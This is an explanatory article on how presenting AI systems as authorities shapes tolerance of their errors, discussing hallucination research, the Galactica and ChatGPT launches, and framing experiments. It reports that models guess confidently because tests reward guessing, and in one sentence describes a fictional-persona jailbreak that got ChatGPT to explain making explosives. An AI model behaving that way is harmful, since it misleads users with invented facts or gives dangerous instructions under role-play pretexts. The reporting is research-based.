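# How presenting an AI system as an authority changes public tolerance of its errors

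## What it means to present an AI system as an authority

Companies and institutions that release an artificial intelligence (AI) system can present the same program as a scientific instrument, an expert, a colleague or a conversational assistant. Framing is how someone presents a system, as distinct from what the system can do. Authoritative framing presents it as a source whose answers people may rely on, such as a scientific tool or a professional. Since at least the 1930s, psychologists have studied how such labels affect responses to human speakers and writers. Researchers now ask whether people forgive the same mistake more or less readily when it comes from an AI system with an impressive title.

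### Why fluent wording is no sign of truth

A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from an enormous amount of text and then produces new text, usually one word or part of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. The first stage of training, pretraining, uses only examples of fluent language, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that none of those examples is labeled true or false.

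A hallucination is a fluent, plausible statement by a language model that is false or invented. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind that announcement, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, with a university and a year, and all the titles and years were wrong.

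Nothing in the grammar of those answers gives them away, and the reason lies in what a model can learn from text. Spelling follows regular patterns, so a well-trained model rarely misspells. A birthday follows no pattern at all. Kalai and colleagues turned this contrast into an inequality. Divide all plausible statements into valid ones (V) and errors (E). Then use the model as a judge, which passes a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Try this judge on an even mixture of valid statements and random errors, and write err_iiv for the share it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The rate err at which the model itself generates errors then satisfies

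err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies, which is normally small after pretraining. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny too. For a birthday that never occurs in the training text the judge can do little better than toss a coin, and the bound climbs towards 1. A related result is easier to picture: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

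A model can avoid this by declining to answer. Later training could in principle teach it to do so, but most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess that might be right scores better on average than no answer. OpenAI gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and gave no answer to the other 52%. A ranking by correct answers alone puts the older model first. Human preferences also encourage guessing, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), because the people whose ratings steer later training often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

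Models have improved a good deal since then. Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers tested twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 for 50 well-known quirks of language models. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared, and the newest models hardly ever invent references. Other kinds of error have been more persistent. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models, none of them among today's strongest, and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the software packages they mentioned did not exist. The best of the five was about level with the best model of 2024. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) records that court filings by prominent law firms still contained hallucinations in April 2026, so the errors had got past people who read closely for a living. For *Wrong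 on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current.

Errors are also more common on subjects that readers know little about. The rarer a concept is in the training text, the more likely a model is to fabricate something about it, and *PhantomBench* (2026) points to medicine and law, where many terms are rare and people consult a model because they lack the expertise themselves.

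### Frames and the channels that carry them

Readers who cannot check an answer have to judge it by its context. In research on persuasion, Chaiken (1980) contrasted the view that people process a message in detail with a "heuristic" view, that they often rely on simple rules instead. One such rule is "experts are usually right", and a label is enough to make people apply it.

An AI system can be presented as an authority through its name, its launch text, its interface and the tone of its answers. A page laid out like an encyclopedia entry, for example, invites a different reading from a chat window. The product may also have a job title, such as "tutor", "analyst" or "adviser", or the backing of an institution, as when a hospital or university puts its crest on it. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, lists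 realistic voices, named personas and personality cues among the design choices that can raise trust.

Five frames recur often enough to need names.

- **Scientific instrument.** The paper that introduced Meta's model *Galactica* (2022) offered a system that can "store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge".
- **Expert or professional.** Companies liken a model's intelligence to that of someone with an advanced degree, as Brookings observes. Members of the public do something similar unprompted. "AI is like a professor because it always has the answer", wrote one participant in a survey by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*.
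- **Colleague.** Here the system takes on part of the work. Marketing departments favour the word "agents"; another participant in the same survey described "something that you can delegate certain tasks".
- **Conversational assistant.** Google's chatbot Gemini uses the word "helper" for itself, an example that two speakers gave at a workshop covered in AIhub's *Review of "Exploring metaphors of AI"* (2025).
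- **Research preview.** The developer offers the system as an object of study. A model card, the technical summary that accompanies a released model, can do this in one line: Meta AI's *galactica 120b* (2022) gives the primary intended users as "researchers studying language models applied to the scientific domain".

Describing an AI system as an instrument or an expert clearly presents it as an authority, while describing it as a research preview does not. Describing it as a colleague or an assistant falls somewhere between, because people act on a colleague's work but also expect to check it. The instrument and research-preview examples describe the same system, so channels can contradict each other, and a user's impression depends on which channel they encountered.

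### Source credibility, warmth and competence

Hovland and Weiss (1951) ran the classic experiment on the effect of a source's name alone, reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. Source credibility is how believable a source seems to its audience. They gave Yale history students short articles on four disputed topics, including whether a practicable atomic submarine could yet be built. Each article had a version for and a version against, and each version appeared under one name for some students and a different name for others. For the submarine article, the names were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7% of the students rated trustworthy, and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1.3% rated trustworthy.

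Right after reading, opinion had moved towards the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases when the named source was credible and 6.6% when it was doubtful. Scores on a quiz about the facts in the articles were almost the same, at 84.0% and 81.5%, so the name affected what the students accepted but had little effect on how much they learned. The effect on opinion varied by article. It was very large for the one on submarines (36.0% against 0%) and slightly reversed for the one on the future of cinemas. Four weeks later the effect had nearly disappeared, because agreement with the credible sources had dropped and agreement with the doubtful ones had risen to about the same level.

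Hovland and Weiss also asked students whether the facts in the article justified the author's conclusion. Among students who already agreed with the conclusion, 71.7% said yes when the article carried a credible name and 51.2% when it carried a doubtful one. Among the other students, the figures were 50.0% and 36.7%. Students judged the same reasoning more favorably under a credible name, which seems to conflict with the idea that authority makes audiences harsher. But nobody had planted an error in the articles, and the students never caught Oppenheimer being wrong. The experiment also had no neutral source, so it doesn't show whether the credible names helped or the doubtful ones hurt, as Hovland and Weiss noted.

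Their questionnaire asked only about trustworthiness. In later work, Hovland and his associates divided credibility into expertise (whether the source seems able to make valid statements) and trustworthiness (whether it seems willing to state what it believes to be valid). A tobacco company's chemist may score high on expertise and low on trustworthiness. The division is slightly odd for a language model, since many people doubt that a program has intentions it could be honest about. They still rate chatbots on both, however.

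Research on how people form impressions of each other uses a similar pair of terms, competence and warmth, which partly overlaps with the first. Competence is the perceived ability to act capably and intelligently. Warmth is how friendly, caring, well-intentioned and trustworthy someone seems. People expect competence but hardly any warmth from an AI system presented as a scientific instrument, while they expect warmth and more modest competence from one presented as an assistant.

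### The frames people already bring

People already have ideas about AI before they read a system's launch text. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng and colleagues asked 12,933 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". After removing answers that looked machine-written, among others, they had 11,790 usable metaphors, which they sorted into 20 main groups with clustering software and then by hand. The largest groups were tools (calculators, engines, Swiss Army knives) and brains, with about 10% each. Search engines made up 9%, assistants 8%, teachers 3%, friends 2%, gods 1% and thieves 0.5%.

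The team then scored every metaphor by computer. A language model scored human-likeness by estimating whether "he" or "she" would fit in place of "AI" better than "it". Other software scored warmth and competence by measuring how close the wording was to established lists of warm, cold, competent and incompetent words. Over the period, human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. "Computer" and "search engine" became less common, while "assistant", "friend" and "teacher" became more common. Americans were moving away from the image of AI as a cold authority, though the rise of "teacher" suggests that some wanted a warmer authority.

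These perceptions were correlated with trust. Age, gender, ethnicity and how much people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors and the three scores raised that to 21%, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. The survey also can't show whether the perceptions affect trust, because people who already trust AI may choose kinder comparisons.

The survey answers suggest that a metaphor for AI can imply how much error to allow it, though the survey did not measure this. One participant compared AI to a professor who "always has the answer", another to a personal assistant who will "get tasks done right… most of the time", and another to an uncle who is right half the time. A participant who compared AI to a scientific calculator added that it "still needs input to have an accurate output", which puts at least part of the responsibility for errors on the user.

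### What "error tolerance" covers

Error tolerance is how much error people accept before they rate a system lower, stop relying on it, assign blame or call for its withdrawal. These four reactions all depend on a fifth factor, whether anyone notices the error. Studies tend to measure one or two of the five and present the results as findings about tolerance in general.

In an invented case, a county puts the same question-answering system into two libraries. It is labelled "Housing Law Adviser, approved by the County Legal Office" in the north library and "HousingBot (trial version)" in the south library. Before using them, visitors rate the Adviser 9 out of 10 and HousingBot 6. Each system then gives 100 visitors the same wrong notice period for ending a tenancy.

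| | Housing Law Adviser | HousingBot (trial) |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors who notice the error | 10 | 40 |
| Average rating afterwards, all visitors | 8.5 | 5.6 |
| Fall in rating among those who noticed | 5 points | 1 point |
| Visitors who would use it again | 92 | 90 |
| Those who noticed and blame the county | 9 of 10 | 8 of 40 |
| Visitors who want it removed | 6 | 2 |

Whether the grand title seems to help or hurt the system depends on whose responses a researcher counts. Accurate average ratings would suggest that the title protects the system, while equally accurate interviews with only the people who spotted the mistake would suggest that it does the system serious harm. The Adviser keeps its high average because 90 people left with the wrong notice period and did not complain, which is not tolerance in any useful sense.

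With these measures separated, we can state three testable claims about authoritative framing. The first is that it *raises expectations*, so that people who see the grander label predict fewer errors before using the system. The second is that it *lowers tolerance*, so that people who notice an error lower their rating of the system more, abandon it sooner or more often want it removed. The second claim does not follow from the first, because high expectations may make a shortfall look worse (contrast) or make the experience seem better than it was (assimilation). The third is that it *shifts blame*, though the direction is disputed. In the invented libraries, the official title shifts blame towards the county that vouched for the system. Brookings argues that describing a system in human terms, as something that judges and decides, shifts blame away from the people and institutions that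 built and deployed it.

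## Galactica and ChatGPT: similar flaws, different receptions

Meta released Galactica on 15 November 2022 as a model for scientists and took the public demo down two days later. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a chatbot on 30 November, and two months later it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, according to VentureBeat (2023). Both systems mixed invented facts into fluent prose. Their different receptions could be evidence that people forgive a chatbot for errors they would not accept from a scientific authority, but the launches also differed in many ways besides how the companies described the systems.

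### How Meta presented Galactica

Scientists publish far more than anyone can read. Meta's paper *Galactica: A Large Language Model for Science* argued that search engines only point to documents, whereas a language model could organize the knowledge itself and write literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes on request. Meta's researchers expected such models to become the next interface between people and scientific knowledge. They also reported using Galactica to help write the paper, including its abstract and conclusion.

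Meta promoted Galactica more boldly at its public launch. The demo's website offered "a new interface to access and manipulate what we know about the universe", as quoted in Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022). Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted that users could type in a text and Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". In a more careful tweet, as Rettberg remembers it in *Generating research papers reveals our cliches*, LeCun wrote that Galactica "won't write papers automatically for you" but would make writing them less of a mental effort.

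Hopes for Galactica rested largely on its training text, which contained 106 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The 48 million papers in it supplied 83% of the tokens, and most of the rest came from code, reference works and scientific databases. Only 1% came from ordinary web pages, whereas social media conversations made up half of the training text for Google's model PaLM.

Galactica's test results were good for 2022. On MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, the largest Galactica model scored 20.4%, while PaLM, which was more than four times its size, scored 8.8%. Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on mathematics, scored 33.6%. The team also gave Galactica the names of 434 well-known equations and checked by hand whether it produced the right formulas in LaTeX, the typesetting code that scientists use. It got 68.2% right, and OpenAI's GPT-3 got 49.0%. Galactica did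 best in mathematics, with 83.5%, and worst in economics, with 36.4%.

Those scores beat the competition, but Galactica still got a third of the famous formulas wrong, which is too many for a reference work. The paper was fairly open about such limits. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on health, law, finance and other subjects, Galactica picked the true answer 26% of the time, which was better than two rival models but, as the paper acknowledged, still low. When asked to supply a reference that had been removed from a real paper, Galactica named the right one 36.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best of three conventional search methods. Another reference might have suited the passage equally well, so this score doesn't quite measure truthfulness. The paper also said that any production use of language models would need a further layer to verify their output.

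The model card also included a warning that Galactica was "often prone to hallucination", especially on less popular and less cited concepts, and that training on academic text did not prevent this. A reader quoted the warning in the comments under *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog.

### What the critics found

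Scientists were sharing Galactica's bad output within hours of its release. MIT Technology Review reported that it wrote about the history of bears in space as readily as about the speed of light, and that it made up papers, sometimes attributing them to real authors. Vice reported that some of its references led to code repositories that did not exist.

Anyone could doubt Galactica's claims about space bears, but its subtler mistakes worried people more. Researchers writing in The Conversation asked it to explain concepts from their own fields, and it used the right buzzwords but mixed up the details of related algorithms. Ars Technica mentioned wrong dates and animal names that only someone who knew the subject well would catch. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, had Galactica write an encyclopedia entry about himself and judged 85% of it incorrect,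 as The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reported. Rettberg, who works in the humanities, got an answer that falsely described feminist critics of hypertext as having written mostly about plot.

Other complaints had little to do with accuracy. Users entered racist prompts and received text in the same scholarly tone, and one user obtained a wiki entry on a fictional paper about the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta had installed filters against such content, but these also drew a complaint. Willie Agnew, a computer scientist, found that "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing.

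Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, made the most fully argued objection after testing Galactica on subjects he knew. "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative," Black wrote, and he called it dangerous. He expected such text to slip into real submissions because it was grammatical and seemed genuine. Researchers would be cited for papers they never wrote, and later papers would copy those citations. He thought a warning about hallucinations was not enough, since nobody could recall the text once it was circulating.

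The Conversation's writers argued that if only an expert can check one of Galactica's explanations, the people who need the explanation can't safely use it. The biologist Carl Bergstrom, in press coverage that WCP Blog reposted, blamed the trouble on Meta's presenting the system as a place to get facts.

Only Bergstrom's complaint is directly about framing. Black and The Conversation objected to the style of the text, which Galactica had learned from millions of papers. Its invented references would have looked just as convincing in a manuscript if Meta had labeled it a trial version. But the label and the style both suggested authority, and visitors to the demo encountered them together.

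Some responses were more favorable. Miles Cranmer, an astrophysicist at Princeton, was glad to see the work but advised people to treat Galactica as an advanced search of incomplete secondary sources and never to trust it as it stood. Rettberg thought summaries of existing research could be very helpful if they came with references, and noted that all large language models made things up.

### Explanations from inside Meta

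Ross Taylor, who led the research on Galactica, wrote in a message that Willison (2023) reproduced a year after the launch that eight people had done work for which other companies used about ten times as many. They were overstretched and released a base model, one that had only been pretrained, "without checks". They had assumed good faith. The demo carried "four disclaimers about hallucinations", and the team expected people to look at the model with its faults in mind. They also wanted to collect scientists' questions, but journalists asked about things outside the model's domain. Taylor acknowledged that the team "should have known better".

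In *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, Taylor later gave Lambert a technical reason for Galactica's bad references. The team had raised the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, to 0.7 for the demo. They did this because it improved the prose, but it made the citations worse. The public therefore saw a system that was worse at referencing than it needed to be.

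Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, blamed Galactica's reception on people's expectations. Pineau told VentureBeat that Galactica was "absolutely a research project" with a low-key release, but people suddenly treated it as a product that would write their papers for them. "The gap between the expectation, and where the research was, was too big," Pineau said. Pineau conceded that Meta had probably misjudged those expectations and had published no guide to responsible use.

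LeCun blamed the critics, tweeting on the day the demo closed: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" In comments under the Columbia blog post, he described Galactica as a very good predictive keyboard. He said most of the criticism came from people who had never tried it, and some of the worst came from prejudice against anything connected with Meta. He compared complaints about the crushed-glass article to banning kitchen knives because someone could stab people with them. The blogger replied that if Meta wanted people to try the demo and find its weaknesses, prompts like that were a fair way to do it.

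These accounts are hard to reconcile. Pineau insisted that Galactica was never meant to be a product, but Taylor recalled an agreement to build it into Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers. "Low-key" is also an odd description of a launch that the company's chief AI scientist promoted on Twitter by promising complete papers.

They also disagree about why the demo was withdrawn. LeCun wrote that the research team was so distraught that it took the demo down without instruction from management. Pineau said that Meta withdrew it to keep people from being misled into using the system. Taylor told Lambert that the true reasons would astonish people, but declined to give them. It is therefore unclear how far the withdrawal reflects the public's tolerance rather than the exhaustion of an eight-person team.

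### ChatGPT's launch

OpenAI described its system much more modestly. Its launch post (OpenAI, 2022) introduced a model that "interacts in a conversational way". The model was free to use during a "research preview", which OpenAI ran to learn about its strengths and weaknesses. Users could report bad answers through the interface and could win up to $500 in credits for the best feedback.

The first limitation OpenAI listed in the post was that "ChatGPT sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". OpenAI gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. The stage of training that used human ratings had no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Imitating human examples misled it, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, while the examples reflected what the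 human writer knew. OpenAI also warned that ChatGPT might answer a question correctly in one wording and claim not to know in another, that it was wordy and guessed at the meaning of unclear questions, and that it would sometimes follow harmful instructions.

Journalists found ChatGPT's errors at once. Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* collected the coverage from the first half of December. *Mashable* called ChatGPT "amazing, creative, and totally wrong", and *The Atlantic* advised readers to treat it as a toy rather than a tool. In one example, a user painting a Napoleonic Wars battle scene asked what color to use for the Royal Marines' uniforms, and ChatGPT recommended dark blue, although the uniforms were red.

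People kept using ChatGPT despite its errors. It came out on a Wednesday, and by Sunday night OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reported more than a million users. Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT* called it "loudly and confidently wrong" at times but focused mostly on what it did well, such as fixing broken code, drafting awkward emails and writing a theme song for a podcast. The advice in *The Atlantic* was essentially to present ChatGPT more humbly, whereas Galactica's critics had wanted that system stopped.

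### Stack Overflow's ban

On Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions and vote on the answers. On 5 December, five days after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow's moderators temporarily banned answers written with it. Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quoted their reasons: too few of the answers were correct, the wrong ones looked plausible, and anyone could produce them in seconds without the expertise to check them. Users who kept posting them would face sanctions, even if the posts would otherwise have been acceptable. The ban lasted, and by 2024 a report linked in *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership* described a policy against generative AI that had been in place for years.

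Later research supports the moderators' description. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) put 517 questions from the site to the free version of ChatGPT, went through its answers sentence by sentence, and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. They then showed ChatGPT's and human answers to 12 programmers, who overlooked the errors in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time and preferred its answers 35% of the time, citing their thoroughness and polished language. The last two figures are rough because the group was so small.

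The ban had side effects. *Unraveling the Impact* reports that the number of questions and answers on the site fell afterwards, with signs of fewer first-time contributors. Evidently, the moderators either thought accuracy was worth some loss of traffic or did not foresee the loss.

Stack Overflow, which depends on correct answers, banned ChatGPT's output within a week of the chatbot's release, even though OpenAI had warned that it could make mistakes. This suggests that describing a system modestly is not always enough to make people tolerate its errors. But readers on Stack Overflow did not see OpenAI's warning beside the answers that users pasted in. They saw those answers under the users' names, on a site where people expect code that works, which made the answers seem more authoritative than they had in the chat window. Volume also mattered, because a moderator may tolerate one wrong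 answer but not have time to deal with thousands.

### Testing the framing explanation

At least six other differences between the launches could explain the different receptions. Each leads to a prediction that someone could in principle have tested.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Framing | The same system gets harsher judgments as a "model for science" than as a chatbot |
| Training for dialogue | Galactica would have done well under its original label if Meta had given it training like ChatGPT's |
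| Output quality | People who don't know which system wrote which answer prefer ChatGPT's |
| Meta's reputation | A little-known company could have kept Galactica online, while Meta's other models meet hostility under any label |
| An audience of scientists | Experts are equally hard on ChatGPT when it answers in their own subject |
| Offensive outputs | False answers alone would not have brought the demo down |
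| Timing | The same launch a year later would have passed quietly |

Training for dialogue changed what users saw. A base model continues whatever document it seems to be in, so a request for a wiki article on eating glass produces one. Lambert noted that Galactica would write a good poem about a sad goldfish only if the request looked like the heading of a document. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's trainers wrote sample conversations and ranked the model's replies. OpenAI's launch post included a question about Christopher Columbus arriving in the United States in 2015. An older OpenAI model described how excited Columbus was to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506. Behavior like that gives critics fewer absurd answers to share. Taylor doubted that such training would have saved Galactica, but as the project's leader, Taylor may have been too ready to look for causes outside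 the model.

It is harder to say which system was more accurate. Kabir and colleagues measured ChatGPT on programming questions, while Meta measured Galactica on equations and references, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly. Pineau maintained that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training text. Carpenter (2023), in *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative.’*, argued that ChatGPT had reached "a certain threshold of reliability" despite its faults. LeCun called it nothing revolutionary but conceded that it was "well put together". Accuracy also matters less for some uses than for others. Many people asked ChatGPT for theme songs, which can't be false, whereas Galactica's site suggested literature reviews and lecture notes, where nearly every sentence is a claim that might be wrong.

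Several people close to the events blamed Meta's reputation. In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, Ng (2022) sympathized with the researchers but wished they had assessed the risks before releasing the demo. He thought a lesser-known or more trusted company would have had more leeway. Stability AI, for example, had released an image generator with few safeguards and met little criticism. Taylor said that the 2016 US election was still on people's minds. In the terms Hovland's group used for human sources, Meta had high expertise but low trustworthiness. The reception of BlenderBot 3 is some independent evidence for this. Meta had released that chatbot in August 2022 without claiming scientific authority for it, and it also got a lot of bad press. But BlenderBot was incoherent and sometimes offensive, so poor output would explain its reception equally well.

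Stack Overflow's experience supports the audience explanation, since expert programmers there quickly rejected ChatGPT's answers in their own field. But this explanation is also the hardest to separate from framing. By announcing Galactica as a model for science, Meta attracted people who could recognize a fake reference, and Black and others tested it on subjects they knew. Some of what looks like lower tolerance may therefore be better detection. A label can affect how the public receives a system by changing who tests it, even if it doesn't change how any one person reacts to a mistake.

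Offensive output affected the coverage of Galactica, but it seems unlikely to have been the whole reason for the outcry. Ars Technica put "racist" before "inaccurate" in its headline, though Galactica was not unusually bad in this respect. In one test of stereotyping, where 50 means no preference for stereotyped sentences, it scored 60.5, against 67.2 for GPT-3 and 69.5 for Meta's earlier general model, OPT. ChatGPT also produced harmful text. Vice got it to explain shoplifting and how to mix explosives by asking for a story about an AI without morals. It did refuse at first, however, whereas Galactica had only a crude filter. Black's complaint about Galactica, which several outlets repeated, was mainly about false science.

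Timing is the weakest of the six. ChatGPT came out thirteen days after Galactica's demo closed, too soon for the public to have grown used to invented facts, though Pineau may well be right that hallucinations would hardly have been news by late 2023. If anything, reporters had learned from Galactica what to look for, and Vice brought the model up again when covering the Stack Overflow ban.

Two launches are not enough to show how much each of the seven explanations contributed. Most of them point in the same direction, so the outcome would look the same whether framing accounted for nearly all of the difference or none of it. Taylor thought that several factors contributed to ChatGPT's success, and that Galactica would have survived if history had run a few more times. The two outcomes also aren't directly comparable, because Galactica's record consists of complaints from people who noticed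 errors, followed by a decision inside Meta, while ChatGPT's consists of user numbers, which include everyone who noticed no errors. Some visitors found Galactica useful, and Pineau was still getting requests for the model a year later, but no one counted how many would have kept using it.

Meta withdrew Galactica's public demo despite its disclaimers, so warning people about errors does not guarantee that they will tolerate them. ChatGPT shows that a system can become very popular even when its repeated errors are widely reported.

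Comparing more launches helps only up to a point. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) compared what Reddit users wrote before and after a series of chatbot releases. Some were angry about broken promises even though the product was only a chatbot. One complained that OpenAI had announced an incredible voice feature, made everyone excited and then held it back. But the samples could be tiny, with only 24 posts from one short period before the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, so a single post could move a result by several percentage points. Every new release also changes the model along with its description, so measuring the effect of the description requires experiments that keep the system the same.

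## How a description changes the verdict on the same performance

Psychologists have two theories that make opposite predictions about how a system's description affects what people think of it once they have used it.

### Assimilation and contrast

If assimilation is stronger, a user told that a chatbot is an expert may mistake a vague answer for a careful one and rate it too highly. If contrast is stronger, the same answer seems worse when the chatbot is described as an expert than when it is described as a beginner, because it falls further short of what the user expected.

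In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues trace both theories to 1958 work by Sherif and colleagues and cite existing evidence for each. Raita and Oulasvirta found in 2011 that people rated an interactive system higher if they had first read a favorable review of it. Luger and Sellen found in 2016 that people who found hidden jokes in voice assistants began to expect more of them, then were disappointed when they reached the assistants' limits.

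Both processes may be at work in the same person. A simple formula, meant only as an illustration, shows how they would combine:

rating = P + a(E − P) − c(E − P)

Let P be how well the system performs and E how well the user expected it to perform, both out of 10. Assimilation, with strength a, pulls the user's rating toward E, and contrast, with strength c, pushes it away from E, so the rating is P + a(E − P) − c(E − P). If the system performs at 6 and the user expected 9, then a = 0.3 and c = 0.1 give a rating of 6 + 0.9 − 0.3 = 6.6, so the high expectation raises the rating. With a = 0.1 and c = 0.4, the rating is 6 + 0.3 − 1.2 = 5.1, so the high expectation lowers it. For a user who expected only 4, the same two settings give 5.6 and 6.6.

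| | User expected 9 | User expected 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Assimilation stronger (a = 0.3, c = 0.1) | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Contrast stronger (a = 0.1, c = 0.4) | 5.1 | 6.6 |

In both rows, the first user's final rating is well below the 9 they expected, so disappointment alone is not evidence of contrast. To tell the theories apart, a researcher has to compare people who expected different things from the same performance and see who rates it higher at the end.

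Even that comparison shows only the difference a − c. The 6.6 in the first row could equally come from a = 0.6 and c = 0.4, two strong forces that mostly cancel out. A description that appears to have no effect in a study may therefore have two opposite effects of about the same size.

### Hidden humans playing a chatbot

Khadpe and colleagues asked people to plan a vacation by chatting with a travel bot. Participants had to compare packages from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris and choose a hotel and two flights. Five customer-support workers posed as the bot, answering from a database of hotels and flights and saying they did not have the information when a question went beyond it. They kept their tone neutral and did not know how the researchers had described the bot to each participant.

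A single sentence described the bot as "modeled after" a trained professional travel assistant, a shrewd travel executive, a toddler or an inexperienced teenager. A fifth group got no comparison. Other people had already rated these comparisons for competence from 1 to 5, with the toddler at 1.54 and the trained professional at 4.05. After the team dropped 13 people who suspected a human was typing, 140 remained.

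The results for competence supported the contrast explanation. Intention to adopt, an average of two questions about using the service again, was 4.25 out of 5 under the low-competence metaphors and 3.42 under the high-competence ones. Participants were also more willing to cooperate with the bot when it was described as less competent (4.39 against 3.69) and found it more usable (4.02 against 3.58).

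Khadpe and colleagues concluded that people are less forgiving of mistakes by a system they expect to be competent, but their own figures make this doubtful. Before the chat, people in the high-competence groups predicted a usability of 3.10 on average, compared with 2.41 in the low-competence groups. The bot exceeded both predictions, though by less in the high-competence groups, so the experiment compared a small pleasant surprise with a large one. Putting these four usability averages into the formula gives a − c of about −0.64, which is strong contrast, and a P of about 3.4, which is still above both predictions.

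A second experiment, with 20 people for each description, added two descriptions between toddler and professional. Intention to adopt was 4.42 for the "toddler", 3.55 for a "young student", 3.45 for a "recent graduate" and 3.35 for the "trained professional". Only the toddler differed reliably from the others, although Khadpe and colleagues read the results as a steady decline. People who had been given no description judged afterwards that the bot was about as competent as a recent graduate. By that measure, only "trained professional" overstated the bot's competence, and its score was a tenth of a point below that for "recent graduate", a difference that could easily be chance.

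The evidence that underselling helps is therefore much stronger than the evidence that overselling hurts. The benefit may also depend on setting expectations unusually low. Few companies would compare their travel agent to a toddler, and some participants may have been pleased simply because it could find a flight. However, the low-competence average in the first experiment also included the "inexperienced teenager" description, so the benefit probably isn't limited to the toddler comparison.

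Warm metaphors had a different effect. Participants were more willing to cooperate with a bot described by one (4.23 against 3.85), used more words with it (101 against 82) and chatted for about four minutes longer. This only partly fits assimilation, because the metaphor's warmth had no clear effect on whether they wanted to use the service again or how warm they thought the bot had been.

In a third experiment, Khadpe and colleagues found that underselling a system makes people less willing to try it. They described a system to 80 new people and asked whether they would try it, without letting anyone use it. Willingness averaged 2.95 for descriptions that made it sound competent and 1.5 for the others. The trained professional scored 3.35 and the toddler 1.63. A company that follows the first experiment's advice may therefore attract very few users, even if those users are very satisfied.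 Khadpe and colleagues suggest describing the system as competent to attract people, then lowering their expectations once the conversation starts.

In the third experiment, the researchers also asked participants, "How likely are you to tolerate errors made by this AI system?" They averaged the answers with those to a question on cooperation, and the combined score was 2.80 for competent descriptions and 1.58 for incompetent ones. Before using a system, people seem to expect to be more patient with one described as competent. After use, however, cooperation scores were higher for systems described as incompetent. The two results don't strictly conflict, since the later score didn't include a question about errors, but they are a reason not to rely on people's predictions of how forgiving they will be.

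Khadpe and colleagues also asked 50 people to rate the phrases used to introduce five real chatbots. Two of the bots came from Microsoft and shared the same underlying technology. Xiaoice, described as a "sympathetic ear", kept millions of users in China. Tay, described on its Twitter account as having "zero chill", attracted trolls, and Microsoft took it down within 16 hours. The descriptions of all five bots signaled fairly high competence, so comparing them reveals little about overselling. The descriptions of the two Microsoft bots differed in warmth, but the bots also differed in country, audience and platform. Khadpe and colleagues therefore caution against attributing the outcomes to the descriptions alone, as was also necessary with Galactica.

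### Poor replies under an expert label

The travel bot did well by everyone's standards, so it can't show what happens when an impressive title comes with bad service. Rheu, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested that combination in a laboratory with an emotional support chatbot. They labeled the bot an expert or a non-expert and, independently of the label, had it either respond to what the person had written or give generic feedback.

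Responsive feedback improved people's opinion of the bot and made them feel better understood under both labels. When the feedback was generic, people judged the "expert" more harshly than the "non-expert" and felt less emotionally validated by it, according to the abstract on City University of Hong Kong's site. This is a contrast effect after a real shortfall, under a label that plainly claims authority, so it is the most direct support so far for the idea that a grand title lowers tolerance. But the shortfall was a generic reply rather than a false one, and users can tell immediately that a bland answer to a personal problem is missing something, whereas they can seldom spot a hallucination so quickly.

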